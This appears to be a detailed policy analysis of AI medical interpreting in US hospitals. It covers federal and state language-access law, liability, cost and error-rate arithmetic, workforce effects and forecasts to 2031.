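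HHS's letter treats emergencies differently. It gives the example of an ambulance worker who has no other way to communicate and uses machine translation while someone finds an interpreter. Officials thought this could be reasonable, but wanted a qualified human translator to check the translation as soon as practical. That check requires the app to keep a record. The letter does not bind hospitals or later officials, and HHS sent it in December 2024, a few weeks before the administration changed.

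Federal health privacy law rules out some of the best-known translation tools, whatever the rule on interpreters means. Haynes notes that Google does not sign the contracts this law requires for its free Translate service, and that Apple does not sign them for its translation features. A doctor who uses one of these apps with a patient may therefore break privacy law even if the translation is perfect. Hospitals can build a compliant service on Google's or Microsoft's paid platforms.

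### What changed in 2025 and 2026?

In March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States and revoked a 2000 order directing federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English. The Justice Department withdrew its language-access guidance in April 2025 and suspended its language-access website, lep.gov, in July, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*.

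In a July memo, the department also told agencies to consider English-only services where the law allows, and to use AI and machine translation to save money. Slator's *US DOJ Urges Cuts to ‘Non-Essential Language Services’* quotes the department encouraging "responsible use of artificial intelligence". The memo is addressed to federal agencies, though a hospital manager could easily take it as permission to replace interpreters. National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* notes that neither the order nor the memo changes the duties of organisations that receive federal funds. KFF's *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States* reaches the same conclusion about Section 1557.

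Section 1557 also covers health programmes that the federal government runs, such as the Indian Health Service. Its managers have a memo that favours AI, but a regulation requires a qualified interpreter. The regulation should prevail, because the memo limits its recommendation of English-only services to cases where the law permits them.

The language provisions of the Section 1557 rule remain in force after a court challenge to the rule. In *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's gender identity provisions in October 2025, and HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the rest still applies. HHS does not appear to have proposed any change to the language provisions, although the first Trump administration cut back an earlier version of the rule.

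The Title VI regulations have changed more. The Department of Justice (2025) amended its regulations in December 2025 to end liability for "disparate impact", meaning a practice that harms one group more than others without intent to discriminate. HHS followed in July 2026, with immediate effect. The provisions it deleted include a ban on methods that have the effect of discriminating, the kind of regulation the Supreme Court relied on in *Lau*. HHS will still act against intentional discrimination and may treat statistical disparities as evidence of intent.

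This does not repeal the duty to offer an interpreter. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change is limited to Title VI, while the interpreter requirement is in the Section 1557 rule. But Section 1557 borrows its ban on national-origin discrimination from Title VI, and the Mississippi court held that HHS had read too much into another statute that Section 1557 borrows from. A hospital could now more easily argue that if Title VI forbids only intentional discrimination, HHS cannot use Section 1557 to require interpreters from hospitals that do not intend to discriminate. No court appears to have accepted this argument about interpreters.

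### California, other states and accreditors

California's rules mostly apply to hospitals through health insurance. The 1975 Knox-Keene Act requires managed care plans to provide free interpretation wherever their members receive care. Contracts for Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid programme, require plans to ensure that the providers they pay offer interpreter services. A hospital that relied on AI could therefore have to answer to an insurer as well as to HHS. The Dymally-Alatorre Act requires state agencies to provide bilingual staff when at least 5 percent of the people they serve share a language other than English.

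None of these rules was written with AI interpreters in mind. Since January 2025, a newer California law, AB 3030, has required hospitals and clinics to tell patients when generative AI produced a message about their clinical information, and to explain how to reach a human. In audio, the notice must come at the start and at the end. Messages that a licensed clinician has reviewed are exempt. The law suits a chatbot answering a patient's question better than an interpreter, and it is unclear whether a doctor's own sentence, translated into Spanish by AI, counts as an AI message.

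The Joint Commission, the main hospital accreditor, requires hospitals to identify each patient's language needs and use trained, competent interpreters, according to Haynes. Its surveyors check this on regular visits that do not depend on a complaint, so accreditation could influence hospitals more than the distant threat of federal enforcement. But surveyors would have to ask whether the "interpreter" in the record was a person.

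### The same mistake, two patients

The Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination. Martha Sandoval had argued that Alabama's English-only driving test had the effect of discriminating by national origin. After the ruling, only the government could act on unintended effects, as National Law Review explains. Federal agencies are now giving up that power, which LeadingAge concludes leaves people with such claims "effectively without recourse under Title VI".

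Suppose a doctor prescribes the same preventive headache tablet to a deaf patient and a Spanish-speaking patient, and tells each to take it every morning, even without a headache. Both asked for a human interpreter in the room, and staff refused. The video link to the deaf patient's interpreter freezes during this instruction, and he tells the nurse. The AI interpreting for the Spanish-speaking patient drops the word "even". Both patients skip tablets and have a severe attack. Each loses $400 in pay and spends $150 on an urgent visit.

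The deaf patient can argue that staff knew communication was failing and did nothing, which may amount to deliberate indifference. He could recover the $550 but nothing for distress. The Spanish-speaking patient would have to show that the hospital used AI *because of* her national origin. The hospital would answer that it uses the app for everyone who needs another language because it is cheaper and faster. She would probably lose unless she found evidence such as an email showing that managers wanted to drive away Latino patients.

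A Section 1557 lawsuit might not help her, because courts have generally applied the older statutes' limits to these claims. She could still complain to HHS that the hospital failed to offer a qualified interpreter. HHS might then require new policies and training, but there was no mention of payments to patients in the agreements it announced in 2026.

| Route | Deaf patient, frozen video | Spanish-speaking patient, AI error |
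|---|---|---|
| Private suit for compensation | Possible if staff knew and failed to act | Needs proof of intentional discrimination |
| Private suit for a court order | Possible if he is likely to return | Needs the same proof, and a likely return |
| Complaint to HHS | Yes | Yes, under the Section 1557 rule |
| Justice Department suit under the ADA | Yes, and it can seek money for him | No, the ADA does not cover language |
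| Malpractice suit | Possible, but $550 is too little to attract a lawyer | Same, with unsettled liability for software errors |
| State civil rights agency | Depends on the state | Depends on the state; Vermont's took up Maria Ester Gutierrez's case |

The Spanish-speaking patient may have better evidence than the deaf patient. Some AI products save a transcript of every conversation, which could show exactly where the AI dropped the word, while the deaf patient may have only a log showing that a call took place. But the Spanish-speaking patient has to suspect an error before she asks for the transcript, whereas the deaf patient saw the video freeze.

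It is also unclear who would pay for a mistranslation if a patient sued for malpractice. *There's not an APP for That* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on a Google Translate trial, describes liability for automated translation errors as poorly defined. Aliados Health, a network of 14 community health centres in northern California, is setting up a committee to settle such questions before its clinics adopt translation tools. One clinician there summed up the likely answer as "If you sign it, it's your responsibility." That gives doctors good reason to be wary of software whose output they cannot understand.

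### Conditions for using AI

Interpreters' groups have mostly proposed conditions for using AI. The Interpreting SAFE AI Task Force, which brings together interpreters, language companies and buyers, published guidance in 2024 based on four principles: the user's autonomy, safety, openness about quality, and accountability for errors. These imply that a hospital should tell patients when it uses AI, get their consent and let them switch to a human. Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, also accepts AI as an optional supplement that clinicians and professional interpreters supervise. She argues that replacing interpreters would normalize a lower standard of care for people with limited English.

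Disclosure is the easiest condition to meet. HHS already asks hospitals to warn patients that an unreviewed machine translation may contain errors, and an app could play a similar warning in the patient's language. The warning would have limited use because the patient cannot tell which sentence is wrong.

Getting proper consent is harder, because the hospital needs an interpreter to ask for it. Under the Section 1557 rule, a patient who wants a relative to interpret must make that request in private, with a qualified interpreter present. A hospital could handle AI the same way. At the Arkansas contract's price of 77 cents a minute for Spanish video, a human interpreter would cost $1.54 for a two-minute explanation and $15.40 for a whole 20-minute visit. Even if the AI software were free, the hospital would save at most $13.86 on that visit. Many patients would also reasonably ask to keep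 the interpreter for the rest of the visit.

The right to a human interpreter on request would help patients who find that the software is slow, confusing or sounds rude. It would do little about mistakes that sound fluent, such as the missing "even", so excluding certain conversations from AI interpreting from the start is a stronger protection. Asian Health Services uses AI only for written material, and Health Plan of San Joaquin does not use AI interpreting at all.

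The difficulty is deciding which conversations to exclude from AI interpretation. Deeana Jang, a civil rights lawyer whom Haynes interviewed, said that federal rules require human involvement in "critical" conversations without clearly defining the term, so each organisation decides for itself what counts. Opalite sorts content into three levels of risk and flags everything riskier than routine reminders and educational material for human review. But a conversation's risk can change partway through. A patient who calls to move an appointment may mention that she has started bleeding, and the receptionist's app would have to detect that the conversation has become medical and bring in an interpreter.

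### What if no interpreter is available?

The best objection to a strict ban is that it would leave some patients without any interpreter. Staff at Contra Costa Health told Haynes that patients had arrived in the emergency room and in labour speaking languages that neither the hospital nor LanguageLine could cover. For them, an unreliable AI interpreter may be much better than gestures. Feinberg and colleagues also note that clinicians put off decisions while waiting for an interpreter.

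However, AI is least reliable for many of the same patients, as the Google Translate trial found with Burmese and Swahili. It may also cover fewer languages. In early 2026, Jaide supported about 30 spoken languages and Opalite more than 150, while LanguageLine advertised human interpreters in more than 240. If LanguageLine doesn't cover a patient's language, the software may well not cover it either.

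As HHS read it in 2024, the current rule leaves room for AI in emergencies. The harder case is a routine visit by someone who speaks Khmu, a language of Laos and its neighbours, when no interpreter can be found for any date. The hospital might argue that its basic duty is to take "reasonable steps" and that using AI after a real search is one. To support this argument, it could document each attempt to find an interpreter and offer the patient a later appointment instead. Astria Health must document such attempts when an interpreter arrives late for a deaf patient. An exception limited in this way would not cover Spanish, because a hospital can usually reach a human Spanish interpreter within a minute.

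## How far does the video record predict what AI will do?

The video record is a good guide to how hospitals will buy AI interpreting. They will probably start with conversations that nobody worries about, then extend the software because it is quick and cheap. The record is a poor guide to how AI interpreting will fail, because patients could often see when video failed, whereas a fluent mistranslation has no visible signs. Unlike video, AI can also answer at once, keep a record of every word, and improve with each update.

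The argument from the record has five premises:

1. The hospital buys the service, but the patient has to understand through it.
2. The cheaper service comes in as a supplement and becomes the default.
3. Its failures fall on people who can rarely report them.
4. The human fallback weakens as the workforce shrinks.
5. The law arrives years later.

If all five hold for AI, software will interpret conversations it is unfit for, hospitals will not hear about most of the errors, and too few interpreters will remain to take over.

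### The buyer is not the user

The premise that cost drives the choice of interpreting service applies almost unchanged to AI. Price per minute often dominates when health systems choose a service, according to AMN Healthcare's *The Real Cost of Communication* (2025). Cost was also the top language-access challenge in a 2026 survey of 123 people in healthcare, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *8 Requirements for AI Medical Interpreting* (2026). Boostlingo, which sells AI interpreting, helped run the survey, which appears not to have included patients. Jeffrey Miller of Health Plan of San Joaquin told Haynes that if cost and speed become the focus with AI, "quality will not have enough of a voice".

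Clinicians may resist AI more than they resisted video, though. A doctor using video heard a human speaking fluent English and had little reason to doubt the interpretation. In the survey, 59 percent of respondents were not confident that AI works correctly in real conversations, and 54 percent had concerns about accuracy. That caution could fade after a few months of conversations that sounded fine.

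Hospital staff can also use AI that the hospital never bought. Hospitals had to order video carts, but nurses can already use translation apps on their phones. Julie Mills of Boostlingo said that a clinician with one question may open Google Translate instead of looking for the iPad. A hospital that refuses to buy AI interpreting may therefore end up with a worse kind, with no log and no privacy contract.

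### From supplement to default

Video became the first choice at many hospitals, but it did not eliminate on-site interpreters. Hospitals still employed about 5,200 interpreters and translators in 2025.

AI is entering in the same way. AMN, a large supplier of video interpreting, bought the start-up Jaide Health in June 2026. MultiLingual's *AMN Healthcare Acquires Jaide Health to Expand Language Access Through AI Technology* describes the software as support for the administrative parts of a visit, with humans still interpreting clinical, complex and sensitive conversations. In October, Equiti, which owns the Martti video network, bought another start-up, Lexi. Unlike AMN, Equiti plans to use AI in some clinical care, limited to "lower-risk, approved scenarios". Pennic (2026), in *Equiti Acquires Lexi AI to Pair Autonomous Language Models*, gives the example of a nurse's routine check of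 vital signs. If the check reveals something serious, the clinician can switch to a human interpreter without ending the session.

No Barrier, which has no video business to protect, goes further. Its chief executive calls AI "the right default for the majority of encounters" in *Medical Interpreting Where AI Makes Sense. Where it doesn't* (Heldenberg, 2026). He makes exceptions for end-of-life talks, emotionally heavy conversations, consent to high-risk procedures, and any visit where the patient or clinician wants a human. He also recommends AI for complex specialist consultations and detailed treatment planning, which need a qualified interpreter on most readings of the federal rule. The article is a sales page that still contains an editor's note asking for a quotation from an outside clinician.

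Hospitals are more cautious than the vendors. Boostlingo's *AI Interpreting in Healthcare 2026* (2026) reports that 95 percent of respondents were open to AI interpreting and 61 percent were ready to pilot it. In the survey, 85 percent accepted AI for scheduling and billing, with or without human backup, but far fewer accepted it for emergency or inpatient care.

The number of minutes handled by human interpreters has not started to fall either, at least at AMN. Minutes were flat in the second quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, while the price per minute fell 8 percent, according to AMN Healthcare's *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In the third quarter, minutes rose slightly and the price fell 9 percent, according to Lincoln's *AMN Healthcare Services Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). One company can keep its volume by taking customers from rivals, so this is weak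 evidence about the whole market. But it suggests that AI was affecting human interpreting in 2026 only through prices, if at all, and ordinary competition could also explain the lower prices.

### What a hospital saves, and how many errors would cancel it

Hawaii's 2026 state contract lists prices for Spanish interpreting on site and by video. AI prices are harder to find. No Barrier's *AI vs Human Medical Interpreters* puts human interpreters at $1 to $3 a minute and AI at 50 to 70 percent less. The table prices AI at 70 percent below the lowest human figure, which favours AI. It also assumes a two-hour minimum for on-site interpreting.

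| Service | Rate | 20-minute visit | Saving over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site interpreter (2026) | $100 an hour | $200.00 | – |
| Video interpreter (2026) | $0.71 a minute | $14.20 | $185.80 |
| AI interpreter (vendor's claim, 2025) | $0.30 a minute | $6.00 | $8.20 |

Replacing in-person interpreters with video saved about 23 times as much per visit as replacing video interpreters with AI would. Even free software could save this buyer only $14.20 per visit. The financial incentive to replace video interpreters is therefore much weaker than the incentive to adopt them was. Smaller buyers have more to gain. According to Haynes's 2025 interviews, telephone interpreting in California costs $2 to $5 a minute, and video typically costs more. A clinic paying $3 a minute would save $42 on the same visit if AI really cost 70 percent less.

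Harm from mistranslation could easily wipe out a small saving. Suppose a hospital has 50,000 such visits a year and saves $410,000 by moving them all from video to AI. If each return to the emergency department caused by an undetected mistranslation costs $2,000, the saving disappears after 205 returns a year, or one in 244 visits. For the switch from on-site interpreters to video, the same harm would have had to happen once in 11 visits to cancel the saving. The $2,000 is an assumption, so the table shows how the result changes with it.

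| Cost of one undetected harmful error | Rate that cancels the saving from AI |
|---|---|
| $550 (the skipped headache tablets) | 1 visit in 67 |
| $2,000 | 1 visit in 244 |
| $50,000 | 1 visit in about 6,100 |

It is unclear whether real systems would do better or worse than this. The Google Translate trial implies roughly two clinically significant errors in a long Spanish visit, while the interpreter made none in that small sample. Those errors would cancel the saving if about one in 490 caused $2,000 of harm. Most errors do no harm, but nobody has measured whether the harmful share is one in 100 or one in 10,000. If a system made a tenth as many errors, about one in 49 would have to cause that much harm to cancel the saving.

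The hospital might never notice that it had lost the $410,000 saving, because the saving would still appear in the interpreting budget and the patient or the insurer would pay for the second visit. The hospital might even earn money from that visit.

In some languages, AI would save more by removing the wait for an interpreter than by reducing fees. Heldenberg says a telephone service can connect a Spanish interpreter in under a minute and a Mandarin one in two, but Haitian Creole takes 12 to 15 minutes, if anyone qualified is working that day. If a clinician's time is worth $2 a minute, a 12-minute wait costs $24, three times the saving in interpreter fees. In Spanish the wait costs less than $2, and the pauses in software as slow as LingualAI would cost more than that. So the economic case for AI is strongest in languages where interpreters are scarce, which are often the ones it handles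 worst, though newer models may close that gap in quality.

How vendors charge could also change how staff behave. No Barrier sells unlimited interpreting for a fixed annual fee, and says that some organisations respond to per-minute billing with strict rules about hanging up. With a flat fee, a nurse has no financial reason to end the session before the patient thinks of a question. Video interpreting never removed the financial incentive to limit use, because hospitals saved money whenever staff didn't call. Heldenberg (2026) estimates that fixed pricing pays off for most mid-sized health systems at 2,500 to 5,000 minutes a month, or 125 to 250 visits of 20 minutes.

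### Errors that nobody hears

Patients will probably report AI errors even more rarely than video failures, because a fluent mistranslation is much harder to notice than a frozen screen. There is also no interpreter to point out the errors.

The button that calls a human is therefore a weaker safeguard than it looks. In Heldenberg's account, the provider and patient decide when to hand over, not the software. He also wants the software to warn the clinician when its confidence is low, but such warnings could still miss errors like the dropped "even".

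*Telehealth Was Built for Two. Interpreted Care Requires Three* (Rosen, 2026) puts the number of US patients with limited English at 25.6 million, about 50 times the estimate for people who rely mainly on ASL. Patients with limited English have weaker legal remedies than ASL users, but someone is more likely to overhear an interpreting mistake, because many hospitals have Spanish-speaking nurses and few have nurses who sign. This protection is strongest for Spanish, where the software is already best, and almost absent for Burmese.

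AI can more than make up for this if hospitals use its records. According to Haynes, Lexi transcribes every conversation, and clinicians and certified interpreters audit samples. If one visit in 100 contained a dangerous error, a bilingual reviewer who checked 300 randomly chosen visits would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. At 20 minutes each, the checks would take 100 hours and cost about $3,000 at a hospital interpreter's median pay. No hospital could have checked its video service this cheaply, because a call log records only that a call took place.

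The check has to use audio, because any word the speech recogniser gets wrong will be wrong in the transcript too. Recording also has risks. Lopez Vera warns about surveillance and the reuse of patients' speech, and someone afraid of immigration officers may tell a doctor less if the conversation is recorded. Transcripts don't protect patients if nobody reads them, as with Kaiser's records of unfilled requests.

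AI's faults are easier to fix than video's. Haynes mentions an early translation tool that turned "take with food" into "eat it as food". A program repeats such an error in every clinic that uses it, but one correction removes it everywhere. With video, each hospital had to train its own nurses and find the dead spots in its own wireless network. Some limits were also physical, since an interpreter on a screen can't draw a curtain. But because AI tools are updated often, last year's accuracy test may not apply to the current version, so hospitals would need to repeat their tests.

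### What happened to translators

Written translation shows what may happen to the human fallback, because people began using software for translation before interpreting. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared US regions where people took up Google Translate at different rates. For each extra percentage point of use, translators' employment grew about 0.7 percentage points more slowly. They estimated that there would otherwise have been about 28,000 more translator jobs by 2023.

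Most of those jobs were never created, since the number of interpreters and translators was still rising until 2023. With 28,000 more, the 2023 total of 78,300 would have been about a third higher. *AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) found a quicker effect on a large freelance platform after the release of ChatGPT. Translators there got about 9 percent fewer jobs but earned about 30 percent less.

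This seems to be starting at AMN, where minutes are steady and prices are falling. Lincoln reports that the gross margin of AMN's language business was in the mid-30s in the third quarter of 2026, down from more than 40 percent historically. The company plans to raise the margin by using more interpreters abroad, and it has introduced a cheaper tier of service. At a Minnesota Department of Health workgroup in March 2026, one member feared that new pay rates would push providers towards uncertified interpreters outside the state. Lower pay will probably drive good interpreters out before any hospital decides to stop using them.

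TP, the French call-centre group that owns LanguageLine, cut its revenue target in November 2026, and its shares fell 15 percent. The BFM Bourse headline *Victime expiatoire de l'IA, l'ex-Teleperformance TP livre une croissance décevante* describes the company as a victim of AI. Most of TP's business is customer service, so the fall is weak evidence about interpreting.

Live interpreting should take longer to automate than written translation did, because a spoken sentence reaches the patient before anyone can correct it. A hospital that wants human checking therefore has to pay someone to listen during the conversation. Translators can correct a machine's draft before anyone reads it, which made them faster and kept people employed.

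If Spanish interpreting does move to software, patients who speak other languages could also be worse off. An interpreting network pays for its technology and round-the-clock staff with revenue from all its minutes, and Spanish supplies a large share of them. Without Spanish, the remaining languages would have to cover more of the cost. Martti provides ASL on the same platform as spoken languages, so AI could make video interpreting more expensive for deaf patients, whom AI does not yet serve.

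### The people who watch the heart monitors

A closely parallel change is under way for telemetry technicians, who watch patients' heart rhythms on screens and call the nurse when something looks dangerous. Like interpreters, they stand between a patient and a clinician and judge what the clinician needs to know. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI* that Mercy Health's hospital in Springfield, Ohio, is replacing dozens of them with technology that sends patient data straight to the staff. The hospital says this brings critical information closer to the bedside. One local commenter who had talked to several nurses expected it to give nurses more work.

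Some hospitals had already moved these technicians off the ward, as they did with interpreters. Cantillon and colleagues (2016) studied the Cleveland Clinic's off-site monitoring unit, which watched about 99,000 patients in 13 months. The technicians correctly alerted the ward in 79 percent of the 979 emergencies in which the patient's heart rhythm or rate had changed within the previous hour. Cardiac arrests among patients outside intensive care did not rise. Nobody has comparable figures for video interpreting, although hospitals have used it for two decades.

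The commenter's worry applies to interpreting too. Removing the technician leaves somebody else to sort real alarms from false ones. Removing the interpreter means the doctor has to ask the patient to repeat the instructions, and the patient has to notice when an answer does not fit the question. An important difference is that Springfield will learn within months if its new system is worse, because a missed cardiac arrest is impossible to overlook, while a hospital that replaces its interpreters may never find out.

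### The rule came first this time

The law on video interpreting came late. Hospitals were using video by 2006, but the technical standard followed in 2010 and the first important appeals court ruling in 2017. By contrast, the 2024 federal rule required a qualified interpreter before most hospitals had bought AI interpreting software.

The delay will come in enforcement. Interpreter complaints have usually taken two to four years to settle, the Civil Rights Division has lost most of its lawyers, and patients with limited English can rarely sue. HHS also has time to change the rule in favour of software before enforcing it against a hospital. The premise is therefore probably right about when the law will affect hospitals, although it is wrong about the law's text.

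### If AI takes the routine talk

In the optimistic case, software handles check-ins, meal orders and blood pressure readings, and interpreters spend their time on diagnoses and consent. Written translation already provides some evidence for this. Haynes reports that the time saved on discharge instructions at Children's Hospital Los Angeles freed interpreters for more complex cases. At Asian Health Services, AI drafts gave staff more time for difficult interpreting.

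Software could also reach patients who now have no professional interpreter. In one trial of Spanish-speaking families, half of the recorded interactions took place without one. When a nurse has a quick question at night, the alternative to AI is often gesturing or asking a relative to interpret.

Whether patients get the benefit depends on what the hospital does with the time saved. For example, ten interpreters who each interpret for five hours a day can cover 150 conversations of 20 minutes. If patients need 250, 100 go without. If AI then takes the 150 routine conversations, the interpreters have only the 100 hard ones left.

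- With all ten interpreters, each hard conversation can last 30 minutes instead of 20, and no patient goes without.
- With seven, each hard conversation gets 21 minutes, and the hospital keeps most of the gain as savings.
- With five, the team can cover only 75 hard conversations, and the other 25 go to the software or to nobody.

After video arrived, some hospitals chose badly. MetroWest and South Shore closed their interpreter departments, and Yale allowed in-person interpreters for fewer kinds of appointments. But hospitals as a whole kept about as many interpreters as before. The saving from AI is smaller, so a manager has less to gain by dismissing the last five interpreters.

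### A forecast to 2031

These predictions are rough judgements, and the percentages mean little more than "probably" or "probably not". Each prediction has a date and an observation that would refute it.

| By the end of | Prediction | Chance | Refuted if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | AMN's price per interpreted minute falls again | 85% | AMN reports a flat or rising price for the year |
| 2027 | AMN's minutes in the third quarter are at least 5% below a year earlier | 30% | Minutes hold, grow or fall by less |
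| 2028 | A blinded trial finds that AI makes no more clinically significant errors in Spanish than qualified interpreters | 85% | Every such trial finds more errors, or none appears |
| 2028 | A US group of five or more hospitals says AI is its first choice for routine bedside talk in Spanish | 75% | No group says so |
| 2029 | HHS states in a rule or guidance whether AI may interpret clinical conversations without a human | 40% | HHS stays silent |
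| 2029 | A US hospital publishes an error rate from at least 1,000 real AI conversations | 55% | Studies still use scripts, or only satisfaction ratings |
| 2030 | A federal agency announces a finding or settlement over a hospital's AI interpreter | 35% | No case appears |
| 2031 | Federal figures for 2030 show fewer than 4,500 interpreters and translators in hospitals | 55% | The count is 4,500 or more |
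| 2031 | A hospital shows that more of its consent discussions had a human interpreter after it adopted AI | 35% | Published figures show no rise, or nobody publishes any |
| 2031 | A US hospital routinely uses AI alone to interpret clinical conversations in ASL | 20% | Hospitals still use humans, or only pilot the software |

The price forecast for 2027 is one of the two safest, because AMN's chief executive expects prices to keep falling, though by mid-single digits rather than high single digits. A fall in minutes is much less likely so soon. AMN's minutes held up in 2026 despite what the company called pressures on the population with limited English, and only 61 percent of the surveyed organisations were ready for even a pilot.

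By 2028 the software will probably be as accurate as human interpreters in Spanish. LingualAI was already close to them in conveying meaning, and models have improved since. The hospital announcement seems likely because Equiti already offers AI for vital-sign checks and No Barrier offers it for much more. It would come sooner without the federal rule.

The two forecasts for 2029 concern evidence and rules. Software makes a large study cheap, and Lagonsin reports that Monash Health in Australia is evaluating its tool during real consultations. But vendors may prefer not to publish a bad error rate, so the chance that the first forecast comes true is only a little above half. HHS has a motive to settle the question because the Justice Department is urging agencies to use AI, but it has not changed the language provisions so far.

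Federal enforcement over AI interpreting is unlikely before 2031, both for the reasons that slowed enforcement over video and because patients will seldom know what to complain about. Hospital employment of interpreters could rise or fall. It has stayed near 5,000 for years, but the count at general hospitals fell 9 percent between 2021 and 2023, before AI interpreting had spread, and translators' pay shows how quickly the market can change.

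The optimistic case gets a 35 percent chance, mainly because it requires a hospital to both keep its interpreters and measure what they do. Patients might well benefit in places that never publish a figure. ASL gets the lowest chance, 20 percent, because hospital trials have not begun and deaf organisations oppose signing avatars for live medical conversations. AI has progressed quickly enough that this estimate could be too low.
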